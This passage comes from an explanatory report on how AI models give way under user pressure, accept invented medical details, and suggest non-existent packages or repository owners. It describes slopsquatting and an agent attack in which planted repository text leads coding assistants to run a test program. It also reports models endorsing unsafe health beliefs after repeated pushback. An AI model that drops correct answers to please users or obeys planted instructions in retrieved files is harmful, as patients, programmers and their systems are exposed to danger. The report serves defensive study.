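To compare these influences, Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of adoption from the kind of question, the model and the type of pressure, including how these combine. They measured its fit with McFadden's $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ln L}{\ln L_0}$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the observed results under the regression, and $L_0$ is their likelihood under a version that gives every conversation the same overall rate. A value of 0 means that the extra information does not help. The full regression reached 0.523. The researchers then removed one factor at a time, along with its combinations with the others. Removing the kind of question lowered the value by 0.485, nearly all of the fit. Removing the model lowered it by 0.139, and removing the tactic lowered it by 0.009. These drops add up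 to more than 0.523 because some combinations are removed more than once. For example, the combination of question and model is removed with either factor.

The ranking held under several checks, including using each judge alone, but the size of the gap depends partly on the researchers' choices. The questions ranged from the capital of France to a choice between a bath and a walk, so the kind of question could have a large effect. Differences between tactics had less chance to show up because the regression grouped all thirteen conditions into three classes: plain repetition, fallacy and emotion. Within the fallacies, adoption ranged from 9.1% when the user claimed that the model must either agree or not care about him to 17.4% when he said that everyone else agreed, compared with 15.0% for plain repetition.

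So the 0.009 probably understates how much the choice of sentence matters. Even so, no added sentence raised adoption by more than 2.4 points above plain repetition, and several lowered it.

### Giving up an answer and never having one

A model that repeats a user's false claim may have given up a correct answer it could work out, or it may have been unable to solve the question. Yang and colleagues call the first a flip and the second deference. To tell them apart, they looked at the model's first answers to the same question in the other twelve conditions, before any pressure. They classified the question as solvable for the model if at least 80% of those answers were right and unsolvable if at most 20% were, and they excluded everything in between.

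On deep puzzles that they could solve, models gave way in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%). On those they could not solve, they gave way in 114 of 321 (35.5%). For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 1 of 80 and 13 of 24. Most of the failures on deep puzzles therefore happened because the model had no answer it could defend against a user who sounded sure, not because it gave up an answer it could work out in order to please the user.

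A correct first answer gave little protection either. In 70 conversations, a model began with the right answer to a puzzle it usually got wrong. It ended up adopting the user's answer in 38.6% of these, about as often as when it started with a wrong answer. Two models account for most of these cases, so the exact rate is uncertain, but one correct answer is not a good reason to assume that an assistant can defend it.

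Some of this deference may be guessing. The experiment has no condition in which the user asks again without naming an answer, so a model that guesses again and happens to match the user's answer counts as having adopted it. In about 16% of the deep-puzzle conversations, models had given the user's answer at turn 1, before the user suggested it. But guessing is unlikely to explain why adoption rose with the number of clues, because the larger puzzles also had more possible answers.

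If models defer because they cannot check the claim, letting them reason should help. It did for the two models that Yang and colleagues tested this way. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 solved every deep puzzle for which it returned an answer, up from 69.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%, up from 24.4%. Adoption on deep puzzles fell to 0% for both models, from 19.2% for Sonnet and 12.5% for Luna. Across all the reasoning problems, neither model ended any conversation on the pushed answer.

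Claude ran out of its 64,000-token allowance on some of the largest problems, and the researchers excluded those replies, so the 0% does not cover all of the hardest cases. On personal choices, where there was nothing to work out, reasoning reduced Claude's endorsements of the user's choice from 44.2% of conversations to 25.2%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%. The other six models may respond differently to reasoning, and a shop may not want to pay for maximum reasoning on every customer message.

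### A study in which the wording did matter

In *Talked Out of the Truth* (August 2026), Islam, Okuyama and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about tactics. They tested five models that read images and reason before answering, using questions about clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs chosen to test for stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, then added one sentence that gave a wrong answer, either in the same message as the question or after the model had replied.

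The table gives the average share of answers that moved to the user's wrong one.

| Form of pressure | In the same message | After the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat statement that the answer is X | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claim to be an expert | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Claim that everyone consulted agrees | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| "I believe" the answer is X | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| "I am absolutely convinced" it is X | 24.0% | 23.8% |

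Differences in design probably account for much of the disagreement. Each of Yang's tactics adds a sentence before the same push, in which the user already claims to be fairly sure. If that push causes most of the effect, the extra sentence can add little. Islam and colleagues applied all the pressure in one sentence, so changing it changed everything the user said. Yang and colleagues never tested a flat statement by itself, which was the most effective form of pressure in Islam's study.

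The choice of questions also matters. When adoption is close to zero, as it was on Yang's simple facts, the tactics cannot differ much, and averaging over many such questions makes them look alike. Islam's models gave way about 40% of the time, which leaves room for a tactic to raise or lower the rate. Keeping only correct first answers does not ensure that the model could defend them. The pathology questions had yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time, and Yang's results suggest that it would be easy to talk out of those correct guesses.

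The placement of the flat statement explains less, because even when the statement came after the model's answer, it changed more than twice as many answers as the user's strong conviction did. Placement could still help explain the 57.9%, since a flat statement in the same message as the question might look like part of the problem rather than the user's opinion.

The use of reasoning models is also an unlikely cause. Yang's two models stopped changing their answers under pressure on puzzles when they could reason, while Islam's often changed theirs despite reasoning. This is probably because reasoning helps when it lets the model check the claim. In a follow-up test, Islam and colleagues took cases where the model had changed its answer under all five kinds of pressure, restored its earlier correct reasoning, and asked again with the pressure still in place. The model returned to the right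 answer in 79.2% of cases on the mathematical questions, but in only 31.4% on the pathology slides, where the answer depends more on how the model reads the picture.

The two studies agree on more than their headline results suggest. In Islam's study, the kind of question again made a large difference. When the pressure came in the same message as the question, models' reasoning shifted towards the wrong answer 63.6% of the time on pathology slides and 15.9% on the questions about stereotypes. Forceful language did not make users more persuasive in either study. Saying "absolutely convinced" changed the fewest answers, but it was no longer clearly weaker than "I believe" once the researchers tried other phrasings. Small changes in wording could matter a good deal. "The correct answer is X" succeeded 68.3% of the time, compared with 47.3% for "It's X".

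The wording of the pushback can also change which model looks most susceptible to it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models on short moral dilemmas and compared each reply with a control in which the model answered again without any pushback. In some tests the user asserted the opposite verdict, and in others the user only questioned the model's answer. The two approaches produced almost unrelated rankings of ten of the models. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user asserted the opposite with fair confidence, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. The mild challenge had a larger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 than the assertion did (21.7 points against 13.1).

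Huang and Zhang found much larger effects on dilemmas where a model's own answers had been nearly evenly split, which fits the idea that uncertain models are easier to sway. But Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 points more often under a fairly confident opposing opinion even when all 21 of its earlier answers to a dilemma had agreed. This doesn't contradict the low rates for facts, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answer to check against. However, a consistent answer may still be open to pressure when the model has nothing to support it with.

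### Conversations that go on longer

Yang and colleagues found that 84.0% of the adoptions they counted at turn 4 first appeared right after the first push, and only 6.6% after the third. They conclude that a model that withstands the first challenge usually withstands the whole conversation. That may be true of three scripted pushes, but it does not seem to hold when a user keeps finding new arguments.

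Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, used another model to play a user who argued for a false belief, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, for up to 25 turns. The simulated user answered each reply with a new argument. A run counted as a collapse when the tested model asserted the false belief in its own voice. Four commercial models collapsed in 25% to 51% of runs by turn 5 and in 65% to 97% by turn 25. The models were already wrong at turn 1 in 2% to 8% of runs, so ignorance explains only a small part of the collapses.

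Claude Sonnet 5 was tested in both experiments. It adopted the answer the user pushed on 0.5% of Yang's simple facts, but it collapsed in 42% of Tang's runs by turn 5 and 74% by turn 25. The questions and the counting methods differed. Most models answer more reliably about the capital of France than about how traffic lights work, and Tang and colleagues ended a run at the first collapse, so the model had no chance to recover. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged Tang's experiment, and on the false beliefs it agreed with a human reader 86% of the time. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Tang and colleagues also found that their adaptive user caused substantially more collapses than prewritten scripts.

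Their results also complicate the account of deference. In models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. A model may defer quickly when it has no answer and give up a known answer only after a long argument. They also found that models weakened their position most often after emotional appeals, which had no added effect in Yang's experiment. But the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, and it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already weakening its position.

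### Choosing what to test

The most useful lesson for someone testing an application is to start with a claim that the model cannot check. Suppose the kettle customer says that she bought it twenty days ago, but the order date in the context window shows otherwise. That one line is enough to refute her, like a single clue in a shallow puzzle. If she says instead that a manager approved the refund, and the assistant cannot see approval records, it cannot check her claim. A tester will probably learn more from stating the second claim plainly and repeating it a few times than from adding threats, credentials or distress. The forged board minutes in the newspaper's vending-machine trial contained a claim of this kind.

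Even a simple test should include more than one wording, because some models may abandon a correct answer after a flat contradiction and others after a bare "are you sure?" Pressure can also take longer to work, as it did for the customer who got an 80% discount after an hour of conversation. Recording every turn is worthwhile too, because an earlier wrong reply may already have triggered a payment even if the final one is correct.

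When the assistant gives way, the tester can ask the same question several times in fresh conversations without pressure. If it usually gets the answer right, the pressure changed its answer, and a different model or firmer instructions may help. If it usually gets the answer wrong, firmer instructions could make it more likely to stick to a wrong answer. It needs the missing record instead, or the application needs code that checks the claim before acting on it.

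The percentages will not carry over to a working application. Yang and colleagues gave the models no system prompt, which is a developer's standing instructions. A strict refund policy might make an assistant firmer, while an instruction to keep customers happy might make it more yielding. The models also had no tools. A tool that looks up approvals could let a model easily check a claim it otherwise couldn't, but a refund tool could turn a brief concession into a financial loss. The users followed a script in English, so the experiment did not test customers who notice which tactics work and use them more. An insistent patient who supplies a false medical detail is a different case, because the detail becomes part of what the model has to reason from.

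## Medical assistants given a false detail or an insistent patient

### A laboratory test that does not exist

A customer who demands a refund pushes against an answer the assistant has already given, but a false premise is in the question itself, which refers to something that does not exist or is missing from the record. Suppose a doctor asks, once and politely, what a patient's raised result means on a blood test that does not exist. To answer fluently, the model has to make up what the test measures and what a high result suggests. It has the same problem when a programmer asks how to install a package that doesn't exist.

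In a 2025 study, a team led by Mahmud Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York measured how often models make up further details about a false medical detail they are given. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading models in two rounds. The second round added a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reports that the team used 300 queries and six chatbots, and that the invented details included a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

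Inventing the detail makes the replies easy to score, because any explanation of serum neurostatin must be false. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used the same method for 45 of the 100 orthodontic questions they put to five models. They point out that a plain hallucination rate counts a made-up citation the same as a made-up treatment protocol, although a clinician who acted on the protocol could do far more harm. Omar's rates have the same limitation.

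Medical Economics (2025) reports that, without the caution, the six models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 53%, which fell to 23% when the one-sentence caution was added. A lowest rate of 53% does not fit a range that starts at 50%, so the two figures probably come from different counts.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) followed up with the newer GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's machine-written summary of that paper, says GPT-5 failed to question an invented detail 65% of the time without a warning and 7.67% with one. If these second-hand figures are right, GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o without a warning, but it responded much better to one.

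A false premise can also be a wrong claim about something real. The health questions in *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) open by confidently stating a false medical claim. A model that learned the correct fact in training can contradict the claim. If the question instead mentions an invented test, the model has no such fact to draw on. At most it can notice that the test's name is unfamiliar, but many rare, real tests also have unfamiliar names.

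### The same kind of error in a doctor's note

Omar's group later asked whether the source of a false claim affects how readily models accept it. A commentary carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center says the study tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts drawn from hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts, all containing fabricated medical information. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives nine models and over a million prompts for the same study.) The Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), says that mistakes in realistic discharge notes fooled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. Science-Based Medicine reports that the models accepted only 9% of claims written in the style of a Reddit post.

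*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* also varied the argument around the claim, using a neutral prompt and ten other framings. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that appeals to authority made models more likely to accept a false claim, while appeals to popularity lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points.

It is unclear how much of this comes from formatting. Science-Based Medicine describes the Reddit versions as the same claims in casual language. If so, style is probably the cause. The commentary describes three collections of text, and if the claims in them differed, some of the gap may exist because the models' training data included many rebuttals of popular health myths but not the wrong instructions in the discharge notes.

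Trusting a discharge note more than a Reddit post is also sensible, since doctors' notes are usually more accurate. But anyone can write in the style of a discharge note, so it is a mistake to judge a text by its style instead of its source. An assistant that summarises patient records reads mostly text in this style, so it may copy a clerical error from a note into the summary unchecked.

### Five turns with an insistent patient

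Patients often bring a false belief and then defend it. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) contains 600 five-turn conversations in which a patient tries to get a model to endorse an unsafe belief. They cover 60 topics with clear public health advice, such as not taking antibiotics for a viral infection and not delaying care for stroke symptoms. A physician reviewed the expected safe answer for every case.

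Joy and Farhan ran 20 models under four system prompts, which produced 48,000 conversations. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged each reply safe, unsafe or ambiguous. A reply that included warnings but still supported the patient's belief counted as unsafe. Two people labelled 100 of the conversations, and their labels matched the judge's 92.5% of the time on average, but all 100 came from a single model.

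The last column of the table adds up Joy and Farhan's counts of where each conversation first went wrong.

| Turn | What the patient does | Unsafe replies at this turn | Conversations that first fail here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks a question that contains the belief | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% | 53.2% |
| 3 | Says that friends and family agree | 39.0% | 6.9% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% | 15.0% |
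| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% | 5.8% |

Models gave an unsafe reply at some point in 86.8% of conversations, but at the first turn in only 5.9%. A tester who asked each question once would therefore have missed the failure in about 81% of conversations. Checking only the final reply, at turn 5, would have missed it in about 11%, where the model agreed with the patient only in earlier turns.

At turn 3, 46.3% of the replies were ambiguous, so the dip there is not clear evidence of a recovery. The ambiguous replies often acknowledged a risk without telling the patient that the belief was wrong. Joy and Farhan do not count such replies as safe, because a patient could easily take them as permission to carry on.

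In one published example, a patient has two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), and taking both can lead to an overdose. The open model GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice for three turns, then agreed with the patient after the outside evidence at turn 4 and the direct challenge at turn 5, despite instructions in its system prompt to ignore the user's opinions and corrections and trust its own medical knowledge.

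The turn 1 question also contains a false belief, but the rate there is lower than in Omar's results, probably because of what the models had learned. Their training text contains plenty of advice against taking antibiotics for a cold and none about serum neurostatin. Knowing the right answer helped the models at the start of the MedPRESS conversations but did little to stop them from abandoning it in later turns.

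The table cannot be used to rank the kinds of pressure, because they always came in the same order, and a citation at turn 4 followed three earlier messages. Joy and Farhan shuffled turns 2 to 5 for six of the models. Five of the six still gave at least one unsafe reply in 82.6% to 97.4% of conversations, so the fixed order does not explain the overall result. The benchmark has no version in which the patient only repeats the question, so it is unclear how much the patient's arguments add to the effect of persistence.

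GPT-5.4-Mini resisted best, with 21.9% of its replies unsafe, but half its conversations still included at least one. Larger models were often safer, with clear exceptions. Qwen2.5-72B gave unsafe replies 65.4% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Medical training also helped. MedGemma-4B, a version of Google's Gemma adapted for medicine, gave unsafe replies 46.2% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the general Gemma-3-4B. All these runs had reasoning off or set low where the setting existed. With reasoning set high, GPT-OSS-20B resisted for 1.8 more turns on average, while Phi-4-Mini gave in slightly sooner.

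The test excluded most of the strongest commercial models because of cost and limited access, so the rates describe mainly open and smaller models. Models gave an unsafe reply in 91.0% of the symptom triage conversations, in which the patient resists advice to seek care. This may be the most worrying result, because a patient who is told that chest pain can wait may have nobody else to ask.

### Ten patient records

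A hospital assistant often has the correct answer in its context window. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, give an example in which a patient's record lists a value of 4.2 mmol/L but the user says it is 6.2. An unmodified model agreed with the user and recommended calcium gluconate, a treatment the recorded value did not justify.

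To compare 20 model configurations, Tripathi and colleagues used ten reconstructed hospital discharge summaries. A model first answered a question from the record, such as which hospital service treated the patient. The user then insisted on a different answer at five levels of pressure:

1. a bare contradiction
2. a claim to have rechecked the record
3. complete certainty after several checks
4. a demand that the model explicitly agree
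5. a statement that a doctor named in the record had verified the false answer

The researchers counted it as sycophancy when a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, and as hallucination when it accepted a claim that the record did not support. A third set of prompts combined the two. The table shows how many times out of ten records a model kept the correct answer at the weakest and strongest levels.

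| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | 4 | 6 → 0 | 6 → 0 | 9 → 0 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 10 → 0 | 9 → 4 | 7 → 0 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | 10 → 8 | 10 → 7 | 10 → 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 253 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 8 | 10 → 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not published | 10 → 10 | 10 → 9 | 10 → 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not published | 10 → 8 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 9 |
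| MedGemma 1.5, steered | 4 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 9 | 10 → 10 |

The hallucination and sycophancy scores are less distinct than their names suggest. In the paper's sample prompts, both users state the wrong service and push back. The "hallucination" user says that the earlier answer is mistaken, while the "sycophancy" user tells the model to agree. At the weakest level, MedGemma also did better on the combined prompts than on either kind alone, which is odd if combining them adds difficulty.

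Larger models did much better at the strongest level of the sycophancy test. All eleven unmodified models listed at 31 billion parameters or fewer gave in on every record, while the three open models with 120 billion or more held firm on at least eight. No model in the comparison falls between those sizes, and the models also differ in developer and age, so parameter count is probably not the whole reason.

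Claude Sonnet 5 and o4-mini held on every record at every level. Ten records are too few to show that a model is safe, because a model that gives way on one record in ten would still hold on all ten about 35% of the time. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 differ by only one record.

GPT-OSS-120B performed very differently in the two medical experiments. In one, it resisted even the strongest pressure on at least seven of the ten records, but in MedPRESS it gave an unsafe reply in 78.3% of conversations. The experiments differ in scoring and prompts, but a likely reason is that a single line of the record shows which service treated the patient, while no one line is enough to decide whether a symptom can wait until Monday.

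### Steering the model from inside

Tripathi and colleagues also changed how two small models behaved without retraining them. They wrote pairs of replies to the same question about a record, one faithful to the record and one that gave in to the user. They then recorded the output of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text influences the next token. They kept the heads that distinguished the two kinds of reply and whose removal weakened the behaviour, and calculated the average direction from giving in to staying faithful. While the model writes, the system nudges each of these heads in that direction:

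$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, s\, \rho(t)\, \sigma\, v$$

Here $h$ is the head's normal output, $\sigma$ is how much that output usually varies, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is a fixed strength. A detector sets $s$ between 0 and 1 based on the user's latest message, so an ordinary question gets almost no nudge and an insistent one gets a strong nudge. The factor $\rho(t)$ fades the nudge after the first few tokens.

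In 600 sequences of increasing pressure on 200 other records, the normal MedGemma 1.5 gave in 570 times. The steered model lasted longer than the normal one in 551 sequences and gave in sooner in 12. With Gemma-3-12B, the steered model lasted longer in 487 and gave in sooner in 48. The detectors did not trigger on about 96% or more of ordinary questions, and the answers to those questions barely changed.

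The improvement is large, but the steering examples closely resemble the tests, so a patient who argues differently might not trigger the detector. A developer also needs access to the model's internal activations, which companies that sell access to models such as Claude or GPT do not normally provide.

### When doubt falls on something true

A model that doubts everything the user says would score perfectly on Omar's cases and on MedPRESS, where the suspicious detail is always false, but it would also reject unusual details that are true. The MedPRESS prompt against sycophancy, which tells the model to ignore the user's later comments and corrections, reduced unsafe replies from 58.0% to 43.9%. However, it could also make the model ignore a patient who remembers at turn 3 that she takes a blood thinner.

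Tripathi and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into 100 conversations as if the model had given it, then asked the steered model to recheck the record and correct itself. Steered Gemma never denied information that was in the record, and steered MedGemma did so twice. These results are good, but the test was narrow because the record always contained the correct answer. A real allergy may be missing from the record, and an assistant that only says it cannot confirm the allergy describes the record accurately but does not protect the patient.

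Whether a caution does more good than harm depends on how often false details occur. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 messages contain an invented detail, and that a caution makes the model reject 1% of the genuine details in the other 990. If the caution also lowers the model's error rate from 53% to 23%, as it did for GPT-4o, it prevents about three fabrications but causes about ten new errors. The harm also depends on how the model handles a suspect detail. Asking the doctor to check the name of a test takes a few seconds, but dismissing a real symptom could delay treatment.

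A tester can measure how well a model distinguishes invented terms from real ones by pairing each invented term with a rare real one and recording how the model treats both. If a warning makes the model reject both, it hasn't taught the model to tell them apart. The model needs an outside source for that, so the application can look up a test's name in the hospital's catalogue of laboratory tests before the model explains the result. The catalogue includes rare tests but has no entry for the invented "serum neurostatin".

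Relying on doctors to catch a model's errors is risky. Tripathi and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which flawed model output lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had been trained to use AI. Patients at home have less to check an answer against. When a patient mentions a symptom that always needs urgent care, the application can immediately display fixed emergency advice and keep it on the screen, whatever the patient or model says next.

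## Invented package, repository and domain names that attackers register

Unlike the made-up blood test that chatbots explained in Omar's experiment, an invented software name can become real, because an outsider can register it and put a harmful program behind it. Anyone who later follows the model's advice gets that program instead of an error message.

### How a wrong name leads to a stranger's program

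Most programmers build software partly from packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. They download packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, by typing a command with the package's name. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on these registries and that neither reviews a first upload.

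Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a script that reads invoices, and the script relies on a package that does not exist. The installation fails, and she loses only a few minutes. But an outsider can ask the same model similar questions, notice that it keeps naming this package, and publish one under that name. The next programmer who runs the install command then installs the outsider's code, which can run with her access to files and passwords. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings that people are likely to type.

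The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or break into anything, but does need the model to invent the same name repeatedly. When DeepSeek-V3 guessed Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave a different date each time, so nobody could have predicted the next one. Package names are easier to predict because they follow conventions, and a model that guesses one tends to combine the same obvious words.

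### Package names since 2024

In the 2024 study that later work builds on, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were to packages that did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names, but 81% of these names each came from only one model.

Churilov gave the same 39,969 programming questions to five newer models in April 2026. The table shows the rates from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026.

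| Model | Package references that were invented | Replies with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by one measure and best by the other because it declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the questions. A reply without code contains no invented packages, but it doesn't help the programmer.

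These rates are about the same as those of the better commercial models in 2024, of which GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest at 3.59%. DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, no longer stands out. Smaller open models may still do much worse, and Churilov does not claim otherwise. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low.

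Invented names are easy to miscount. Python programmers install the image package Pillow but write "import PIL" in their code, so a checker that looks for a package called PIL can mistake correct code for an invention. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper made this kind of mistake and relied on package lists from 2025, so they reported higher rates, of 4.62% to 6.10%. For the fourth version, Churilov checked each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart, and compared each package's creation date with the date of the model's reply. These checks lowered the reported rates by about a fifth.

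All five models invented the same 104 names, down from 127 in the earlier versions. This overlap matters more to an attacker than a difference of one percentage point between models, because registering one name could catch users of products from four companies. Outsiders cannot register four of the 104 names, because they are in an npm namespace that belongs to an organisation. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier version of the list and found that PyPI's rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration. Socket, a security company, judged that 12 of the npm names could be registered.

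Just over half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character, so many are probably slightly wrong versions of real names. Churilov suggests that tutorials and documentation often call a package by an informal name, and that several companies train their models on the same pages. If so, one company cannot eliminate the shared names by improving its own training, because other companies' models would still produce them.

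### What happened to the invented names

In late April 2026, Churilov sent the shared names privately to PyPI's security team and Socket. The next day, Churilov accidentally put the whole list in a public code repository, where it stayed until November. This allowed a rare test of whether attackers use such lists.

To test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers, Churilov checked whether published names had been registered more often than comparable unpublished ones. The main comparison group was names that exactly four of the five models had invented. After matching the groups by how often the names appeared and how long they were, Churilov found that none of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones.

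That is weak evidence that publication is safe. With groups this small, the test could reliably detect only a rise from about 1% to about 10.5% or more. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. The result is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if attackers shared such a list.

People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%, within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said he was reserving the name, and a third contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so the number of attacks could be from one to 23.

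At least 23 other package names that the models suggested had once hosted malware that the registries later removed. A model can therefore keep recommending a name after a registry has taken the malware down. The attackers did not necessarily find these names by questioning a model, because some may have been ordinary misspellings of popular packages.

### Small models on a programmer's own computer

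In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one of the small open models that many programmers run themselves, on 300 Python requests. Their detector checked PyPI for every package the model named. If the package existed, a classifier judged whether its listing looked genuine, mainly by whether it named maintainers and linked to a GitHub page. When the detector flagged a package, the model got one more try.

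After the retry, the detector still flagged something in 0% to 10% of requests for routine work such as data engineering, and in 40% to 73% of requests that Raj and Sahu designed to elicit an invented package. Neither range directly measures how often packages were invented, because the retry removed some inventions and the classifier raised some false alarms.

The false alarms also affect the paper's most striking claim, that half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI as "squats" or poor imitations. Raj and Sahu did not audit those packages. Of the 90 flags on existing names, 36 were for "pil", the name that correct code imports to use Pillow. Many of the 90 flags were probably on correct code, for the same reason that Churilov's earlier figures were too high.

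In ten requests that named a nonexistent package, the model used the invented name only once. It switched to a similar suspicious name three times and to genuine packages six times. The chatbots in Omar's experiment did worse with invented medical details, but ten requests are too few to conclude much from the difference.

### Agents that download the wrong project

A programmer who reads an install command might notice a strange name, but an agent can run the command itself. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call the resulting attack HalluSquatting and test it on products used for everyday programming.

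The first set of tests concerned GitHub, a site where programmers publish their projects. A project's address there includes the owner's name and the project's name. People tend to remember only the project's name, so they ask an assistant to download the project and leave the model to supply the owner's name.

Spira and colleagues asked six models for the download command for ten popular projects from 2025 and five from before 2019, 100 times per project and model. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of replies about the recent projects and 0.9% of replies about the old ones, probably because the recent projects appeared too late to be in the models' training text. Many of the wrong owners were existing GitHub users, whose names an attacker could not take, but in 27% of replies about the recent projects, anyone could register the owner's name.

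The researchers then chose one popular project and registered the incorrect owner name that models gave for it most often. They put a copy of the project under that name and tested whether six coding assistants would download it. For the second stage, they added text that led the assistant to run a test program. The table gives the results for that program, with 20 runs per assistant.

| Assistant | Downloaded the planted copy | Then ran the test program | Both stages |
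|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Cursor | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |

The overall rate is the chance of the first stage multiplied by the chance of the second once the first has happened. For Cursor,

$$\frac{7}{20} \times \frac{5}{7} = \frac{5}{20} = 25\%$$

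Fabrication sends the assistant to the wrong source, and over-trust then makes it act on what it finds there. Cursor usually avoided the planted copy, but when it did download the copy, it mostly ran the program. Cursor CLI, the command-line version, downloaded the copy far more often and then ran the program about a third of the time. The two ran the program at similar rates overall, but preventing wrong downloads would help Cursor CLI more often. The assistants used different models, so the table compares whole products and does not show how much of a difference comes from the model.

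Cursor's 25% comes from twenty runs on one project. This is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 47%, and another project could give quite different results.

The paper gives several easily confused maximum rates for repositories. The introduction's "up to 100%" refers to how often models named a project that did not exist, and Windsurf also downloaded the planted copy every time. The abstract's "up to 85%" matches neither result but equals Cursor CLI's 17 of 20, so it may date from before the researchers added Windsurf. Their range of 20% to 65% counts only runs in which both stages succeeded.

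The contents of the planted files did not lead any assistant to refuse to run the program. Because the user had asked for the project, the assistants over-trusted the retrieved files and treated them as the user's own, even though the user had never chosen the repository's owner. Some assistants opened the files without being asked, while Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat did so only after a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

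### Whether the assistant looks first

Most of the wrong downloads happened when the assistant didn't search the web first. Spira and colleagues ran Cursor CLI 1,500 times with three models and five recent projects. The assistant chose the right project in 877 of 939 cases (93.4%) when it searched before downloading, but in only 4 of 442 when it didn't.

Whether a model searched depended on which model it was and on small changes in the request. When asked to download a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21%. When asked to print the download command, Gemini searched in 2% and Claude in 49%. A user has no reason to expect that asking for the command is riskier with Gemini, or that asking for the download is riskier with Claude. Searching did not help with one project whose name matched something else, and all three models still got it wrong about half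 the time when the request was phrased as a question.

Spira and colleagues conclude that the application greatly affects how often the answer is wrong. Gemini CLI rarely searched and gave a wrong owner in 82% of its usable replies, while four of the six models in Cursor CLI were wrong at most 8% of the time. The application may not explain the whole difference, because Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Cursor CLI used newer Gemini models. But within Cursor CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in every run where it skipped the search and in none where it searched, which is a strong case for having the application require a search.

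### Skills for personal assistants

The second set of tests used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands and manage messages on its owner's computer. Users extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Each skill is a folder of instructions and scripts, with a display name and a unique name that the installer uses. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the model has to work out the unique name.

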